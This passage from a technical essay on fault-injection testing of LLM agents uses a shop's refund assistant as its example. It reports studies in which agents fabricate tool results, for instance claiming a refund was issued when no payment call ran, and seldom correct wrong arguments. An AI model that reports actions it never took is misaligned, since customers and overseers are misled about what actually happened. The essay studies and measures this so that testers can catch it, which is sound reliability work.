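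Gurram compared each altered run with a clean run of the same task by the same model. Over 1,085 pairs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in clean runs to 74.5% in altered runs, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). The pairing matters because agents often failed in clean runs too. Only the altered run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the clean run was wrong in 47. Those 47 pairs suggest how much the outcome varied by chance, and the difference of 239 pairs accounts for the 22-point increase.

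Among the 376 pairs in which the altered run executed at least one call and had none rejected as invalid, the error rate rose 44.7 percentage points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This increase is a better guide to what happens once a wrong argument gets through. But Gurram treats it as descriptive because he selected these pairs by what happened after the injection.

Agents rarely recovered from the error. In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 39 others it declined to answer, which counts as wrong here, although a refund assistant would do well to decline payment on an order it didn't recognize. Wang and colleagues also found that agents seldom corrected themselves. In 68 of their 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and agents acted on it in only seven of those. Their sample includes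 only failed runs, so it leaves out those in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered, a problem that Gurram's paired design avoids.

The measured effect depended heavily on the scoring method. Scoring with three language model judges would have shown an increase of 2.5 points, and a crude text comparison would have shown a decrease of 3.2. Both methods compared the agents' answers with reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but don't give the right answer. Gurram's program instead recomputed the correct tool replies and checked the calls, any changed records and the values in the answer. Its verdict differed from the majority verdict of three human annotators in 18 of 85 cases. The recomputed replies supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and the other two were unclear.

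The program counts a run as wrong if the agent never corrects the altered argument, so the scoring rule could account for part of the effect. In at least 135 of the 157 uncorrected runs, the answer was also wrong, so the rule alone accounts for at most 22 pairs, or about two of the effect's 22 points. Earlier versions of Gurram's study, which relied on the text comparison and the model judges, reported that errors spread with a probability of about 0.62. He withdrew that figure after finding that his method had not measured propagation.

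An altered argument is still an imperfect copy of a model's own mistake, because the model in Gurram's experiment had usually produced the correct argument. If the transcript still shows "London" above a reply about Manchester, it contains evidence of the error that would be missing if the model had written "Manchester" itself. To imitate the model's own error, a tester should also write the altered value into the transcript.

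The agents might also have done better in another harness, because this one listed the tools without describing their parameters and models had to guess the parameter names. When Gurram added the descriptions in a later run, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The experiment supports the claim that one wrong argument often ruins a task, but the shop shouldn't expect an increase of exactly 22 points.

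### Tool results without a tool call

Agents sometimes report results from tools they never used. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the answer still claimed an action or a result. No tool had failed in these runs, unlike those in which agents invented data after a faulty reply. Across 13 models, the fabrication rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for the open model Hermes-3. These rates are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge identified.

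The table covers the seven models in the paired experiment.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Increase in errors from a wrong argument | Fabricated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 33.1 points | 0.5% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 34.3 points | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 32.6 points | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 24.6 points | 11.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 36.0 points | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 2.9 points | 14.5% |
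| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 0.6 points | 38.5% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash had the smallest increase in errors, but this is not evidence that it is the most robust model. It called a tool in so few runs that the injector rarely had anything to alter, and it failed about 95% of the tasks with or without the injection. This is another instance of the fidelity problem, and here a benchmark would also have to report each model's performance without faults.

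Most of the fabrication happened because the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. Gurram's harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the call. This accounted for 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool call was executed. The refund assistant's model, for example, might write a request to look up order 4417 and, directly below it, "I have refunded €45".

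The model's output described something that had not happened, and the harness did not block it, so the rate depends on both. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. A developer could prevent much of the problem by stopping the model's output after each call, or by rejecting a final answer if the call before it never ran. The simulated tools do not seem to be responsible. When four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with both kinds of tools, they fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

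If the assistant tells a customer that a refund was issued without calling the payment service, the customer is as badly off as if the service had falsely reported success. A harness that verifies each reply from the payment service would miss this error, because there is no reply to verify. To catch it, the shop would have to compare what the assistant tells customers with the payments the shop made.

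### The six checks for model errors

| Check | Replayed mistake | Inserted wrong argument | Invented tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Take it from the shop's own records | Compare it with wrong arguments in the logs | Look for claims without a matching call |
| Frequency | Review a random sample of decisions | Count wrong arguments per 1,000 calls | Compare claimed refunds with payments |
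| Location | Use a similar request at the same step | Include early lookups as well as payments | Replace the output that should contain the call |
| Persistence | Measure whether the model repeats it | Measure whether the model repeats it | See whether it recurs with the same harness |
| Effect | Let the model continue from the mistake | Put the wrong value in the transcript | Send the claim and leave the records unchanged |
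| Fidelity | Count the mistakes that reached the harness | Count the altered calls that ran | Confirm that no call ran |

The frequency of these errors is easier to establish than that of rare hardware faults, because the shop records every decision. But employees can count mistakes only where the policy determines the right answer. Requests like those of the regular customer and the gift recipient need a clearer policy before anyone can include them in a faultload.

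### When the shop replaces its model

A model's mistakes can change when a shop replaces the model, whereas a hung order lookup is the same fault under any model. On the same 306 clean tasks, Gurram found that GPT-4.1-nano solved 56.5% and fabricated nothing by his program's count, while GPT-4.1-mini solved 66.3% and fabricated results in 12.7%. A shop that switched from nano to mini would complete more tasks, but it would also get fabricated results, a fault absent from its old records.

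Published taxonomies age for the same reason. The traces behind MAST came from models such as GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, yet *MASIF* (2026) took 1,048 of its 1,828 traces from that collection. Old traces can show that a kind of mistake exists, but its share of all mistakes may have changed since. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models fail in characteristic ways even in the same kinds of multi-agent system. A provider can also update a model while the customer's code stays the same. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, such updates can alter the format of replies or the order of tool calls.

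*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that no finite list can cover the failures of language models in all possible uses, but that a list for one fixed deployment can be short. It defines a deployment by its inputs, data formats, users, sources of knowledge, acceptance criteria, policies, length of task and period of time. The definition omits the model, although replacing the model could change the list of failures as much as a new refund policy would.

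They also assume that the number of known failure modes grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At their cautious estimate of the growth rate, finding five more modes takes about 15 times as many failures. If the shop had found eight modes in its first 200 failures, it would need about 3,000 to find thirteen. The estimate is rough because it is based on the final size of published taxonomies, not on a record of when researchers found each mode. It still suggests that a shop with a new model will soon see the common mistakes again but may not see the rare ones for a long time.

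*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a follow-up to MAST, derives a separate set of failure modes from each system's traces. That suits the refund assistant better than a general list, but the shop would have to repeat the work for each new model. Inserted arguments should stay useful for longer than recorded mistakes, because the order database defines which order numbers are valid. The shop would still have to measure how often each new model writes such arguments. If the old model wrote a wrong refund call in 2% of conversations and the new one in 1%, the shop would need about 1,200 conversations with each for the difference to be twice its standard error.

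## Choosing and weighting the faults for one system

The online shop could inject dozens of faults into the refund assistant, so it has to choose which to use and how much weight to give each. Three published proposals made this choice for different purposes. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests whether agents complete tasks when tools fail. (The paper is dated January 2025 but appeared in January 2026.) *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can identify a fault from telemetry, the recorded timing, status, input and output of each step. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines terms for testing monitoring software, which should raise an alarm when a model's answers get worse.

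| | Gupta | Zhang and colleagues | Gaikwad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Timeouts, dropped connections, rate limits; partial, outdated or empty replies; changed formats | Failed or slow tools; timeouts and delays between agents; loops; misdirected calls and tasks; oversized or altered replies; bypassed policy checks | A change in the share of refusals, unsupported answers or policy violations, in all versions of a model or only one |
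| Reason for the choice | Each fault has a plausible source | The list covers the main ways operation can go wrong | Monitoring systems already track such rates |
| Weights | Set by hand | Equal | None |
| What is measured | Tasks completed correctly | Faults identified from the log | Time to the alarm, faults detected, false alarms |

### What the three proposals found

All three lists rest on judgement. Gupta names a source for each fault, such as a load balancer for dropped connections, but gives no counts. In the medium profile, 17.5% of tool calls fail, and timeouts and temporary rate limits each make up a quarter of the faults. In the light profile, 7.5% fail, and the faults are timeouts, slow replies and empty replies. If an agent does worse under the medium profile, the cause could be the new kinds of fault or the higher failure rate.

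Gupta's main result is that agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.9% of runs with the original task descriptions but 88.1% when the wording was moderately altered. Among the faults, rate limits did the most harm, with a pass rate of 93.75%, compared with 96.25% for a mixture of faults. But each figure comes from 80 runs, and the difference of two passes, or 2.5 percentage points, is smaller than its standard error of about 3.4 points. The mixture also did about as well as the three faults tested separately, which averaged 96.7%, so the results don't support Gupta's suggestion that a variety of faults may help agents adapt.

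Zhang and colleagues injected ten faults into five multi-agent applications, such as an assistant that writes database queries. They required each fault to leave a sign in the log that a fault-free run would not leave. This is sensible for a test of diagnosis, but it excludes faults that leave no such sign. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault first in 24.8% of the 250 faulty logs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It recognised failed tools easily but almost never noticed a bypassed policy check, because the log showed an ordinary approval.

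Gaikwad's documents are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They expire after six months and are not standards. Gaikwad defines a fault by how far it moves a measured rate, so two bugs that each raise the refusal rate by five percentage points count as the same fault. This definition suits testing an alarm, which responds only to the rate. A team deciding whether a retry would help needs to know more about the cause.

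In *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (2026), Gaikwad argues for injecting faults because nobody knows exactly when a real incident began, and undetected faults leave no trace in production. In an experiment, testers know when each fault started and can count the ones missed. The paper gives a procedure but no results yet. The procedure calls for at least 20 trials per combination of fault, size, timing and load. It requires testers to repeat any trial in which the achieved change differs from the planned one by more than 10%, which is a useful check that faults were injected as intended. It also treats a change smaller than two standard deviations of the normal variation as indistinguishable from that variation. Twenty trials are still few, because a monitoring system that detected all 20 faults could miss about 14% in the long run (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

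Field data can improve such lists. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend injecting faults from their 27 subcategories, all of which they observed in MCP servers, because injecting generic software bugs may miss problems specific to the protocol. Their observations support including these types of fault but don't establish how to weight them. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of real web services, describes a type missing from AgentNoiseBench's list of tool faults: a plausible, non-empty reply that violates a condition the caller stated. For example, the refund assistant might ask for a customer's orders since September and get an order from May. Gupta and Zhang and colleagues don't list this fault separately either.

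### A faultload for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop is choosing between two designs. Design A keeps retrying failed calls and passes the case to an employee if the retries fail. Design B stops retrying sooner but checks prices and reported payments against a second record. The table uses invented percentages to show how often each design reaches the correct outcome despite a fault.

| Class | Faults to inject | Correct outcome | A | B |
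|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The order lookup or payment service returns an error, once or for ten minutes | A refund after a retry, or a transfer to an employee | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong content | The lookup returns an old price or ignores a date; the payment service reports a refund it never made | No wrong refund and no false confirmation | 40% | 70% |
| Timing | The order lookup hangs or takes 30 seconds | A refund after the delay, or a transfer to an employee | 90% | 80% |

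The workload is real customer messages, which already contain typing errors. The model also makes mistakes during the test, so the shop doesn't need to inject either to compare the designs. Bit flips are too rare to affect the choice of design.

For the weights, the shop could start with the bug-report profile from Iannillo and colleagues, in which explicit errors make up 71.2%, wrong content 19.1% and timing faults 9.7%. Design A then survives

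0.712 × 95% + 0.191 × 40% + 0.097 × 90% = 84.0%

of the faults, and design B survives 81.7%. With equal weights, B leads by 78.3% to 75.0%. The weights alone decide which design ranks first.

Design A is 10 percentage points better on both explicit errors and timing faults, while B is 30 points better on wrong content. If *s* is the share of wrong-content faults, the designs are level when 30*s* = 10(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 25%. B leads above that share and A below it, regardless of how the remaining faults divide between errors and delays.

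The bug reports contain 0.191 / 0.809 = 0.236 wrong-content faults for each fault of another kind. At a 25% share, that ratio would be 0.333, which is 1.41 times as high. So B also leads if the bug reports understate wrong-content faults relative to other faults by a factor above about 1.41. That would happen if developers were less than 71% as likely to report a wrong price as an error message. This seems likely because silent faults often go unnoticed, but we can't confirm it from the reports alone.

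The shop can replace the borrowed weights with its own counts, but these may not settle the ranking. Suppose it logs 40 explicit errors and timing faults per 10,000 calls, and employees find 2 wrong replies in a random sample of 1,000. The estimated share of wrong-content faults is 20 / 60 = 33%, which favours B. But the 95% confidence interval for the number of wrong replies runs from about 2 to 72 per 10,000, so the share could be from 6% to 64%. If employees checked 10,000 replies and found 20 errors, the range would still be 23% to 44%, which includes the 25% where the ranking changes. Another company's figures would be a poor substitute. *LLM Incident Metrics Terminology* (Gaikwad, 2026), a third draft, warns that incident figures are not comparable between operators.

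Some rankings depend much less on the weights. In the tests by Mazumder and Lia, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all 40 scenarios with visible tool faults and 19 of 40 with bad data, while DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 39 and 29. Gemini would lead only if visible faults had more than 10/11 (about 91%) of the combined weight of these two categories. Its lead on visible faults is also only one scenario, so DeepSeek is the safer choice for almost any realistic mixture of the two fault types.

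A single score can also change a great deal without changing the ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-v4-pro included the right fault among its top three guesses in 34.0% of the faulty logs. It did so for 24 of 25 failed tools, 4 of 25 altered replies and 11 of 25 slow tools. If these three faults stood for explicit errors, wrong content and timing faults, and were weighted by each category's share of the bug reports, its score would be 76%.

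### Severity and exposure

So far, every failure has counted the same. Suppose instead that a failure after an explicit error or a delay costs the shop €2 of an employee's time, while a failure after wrong content costs €30. With the bug-report weights, the average cost per fault is

0.712 × 5% × €2 + 0.191 × 60% × €30 + 0.097 × 10% × €2 = €3.53

for design A and €1.97 for design B. B is now much cheaper, although it survives fewer faults.

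Doubling the cost of a failure affects this comparison the same way as doubling its frequency, so B has the lower cost whenever a wrong-content failure costs more than 1.41 times as much as any other failure. The corrections for frequency and cost multiply. If bug reports understate wrong-content faults by a factor of 1.2, and each resulting failure costs 1.2 times as much as the others, the combined factor is 1.44, which puts B ahead. A lost reply from the payment service would need its own row in the faultload, because a double refund costs far more than a delay.

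A fault profile is also harsher on tasks that take more tool calls, because each call can have a fault. In Gupta's fault-free runs, a simple agent made an average of 2.1 calls per scheduling task and 5.4 per travel booking. With faults in 17.5% of calls, about 33% of scheduling tasks and 65% of bookings of those lengths would have at least one.

Design B needs an extra call to compare records. Suppose 1% of calls have a fault, and A makes four calls per conversation while B makes five. In 1,000 conversations, A has about 40 faults and B about 50. With equal weights, A fails to handle 40 × 25.0% = 10.0 of its faults and B 50 × 21.7% = 10.8, so the extra call makes B slightly worse than A. With the bug-report weights, B is now better only if the combined correction for cost and under-reporting exceeds about 2.6, instead of 1.41.

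The €30 failures easily meet that condition, since they cost 15 times as much as the others. Per 1,000 conversations, faults would cost the shop about €141 with design A and €99 with design B. This assumes that a fault in the extra call does as much harm as one in any other call, which may overstate B's cost, since B could still use the original reply if the comparison failed.

### How much fault-free runs vary

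In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester who used one fault-free run of each task as the reference for measuring a fault's effect would therefore find about 37 differences across 100 tasks even without injecting a fault.

With a timeout, 59.6% of Kraishan's runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run. This differed from the fault-free baseline by 3.7 points, which is within the normal variation. A tester who expected perfect agreement would wrongly conclude that timeouts had changed the outcome in about 40% of runs. Renamed parameters gave a similar result (59.2%). Only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%.

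A simplified calculation shows how repeated runs help identify a task's usual end state. Suppose every task has two possible end states and the usual one occurs with probability *p*. Two runs then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 63.3% agreement implies that *p* is about 0.76. A single reference run would end in the unusual state for about one task in four. The majority result of five runs would be the usual state about 90% of the time.

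The fault-free baseline also depends on the model. Agreement ranged from 41.7% to 84.4% among Kraishan's six models, so a team that tests designs built on different models needs separate fault-free runs for each. Timing also varies. Zhang and colleagues added a delay of about 15 seconds to messages between agents and compared each run with a single fault-free run of the same task. The measured difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds because the receiving agent's working time varied, even with greedy decoding.

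The refund assistant is easier to score than most agents because the tester can check each outcome against the shop's records, which show the correct refund, instead of against another run. The tester still needs repeated fault-free runs, since each design will sometimes pay the wrong amount without any injected fault. If design A gets 88% of refunds right without faults and 80% with them, the faults account for 8 percentage points of its 20% error rate.

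The number of runs needed depends on what the shop wants to compare. With the invented success rates, the overall scores are 84.0% and 81.7%, and the shop would need about 2,000 faulty runs per design for the difference to be twice its standard error. Testing each class separately takes far fewer runs. By the same standard, about 20 runs per design would reveal the 30-point difference on wrong content, 70 the difference on explicit errors, and 100 the difference on timing faults. These figures are minimums and assume independent runs. Publishing the three results separately also lets another shop apply its own weights without repeating the experiment.
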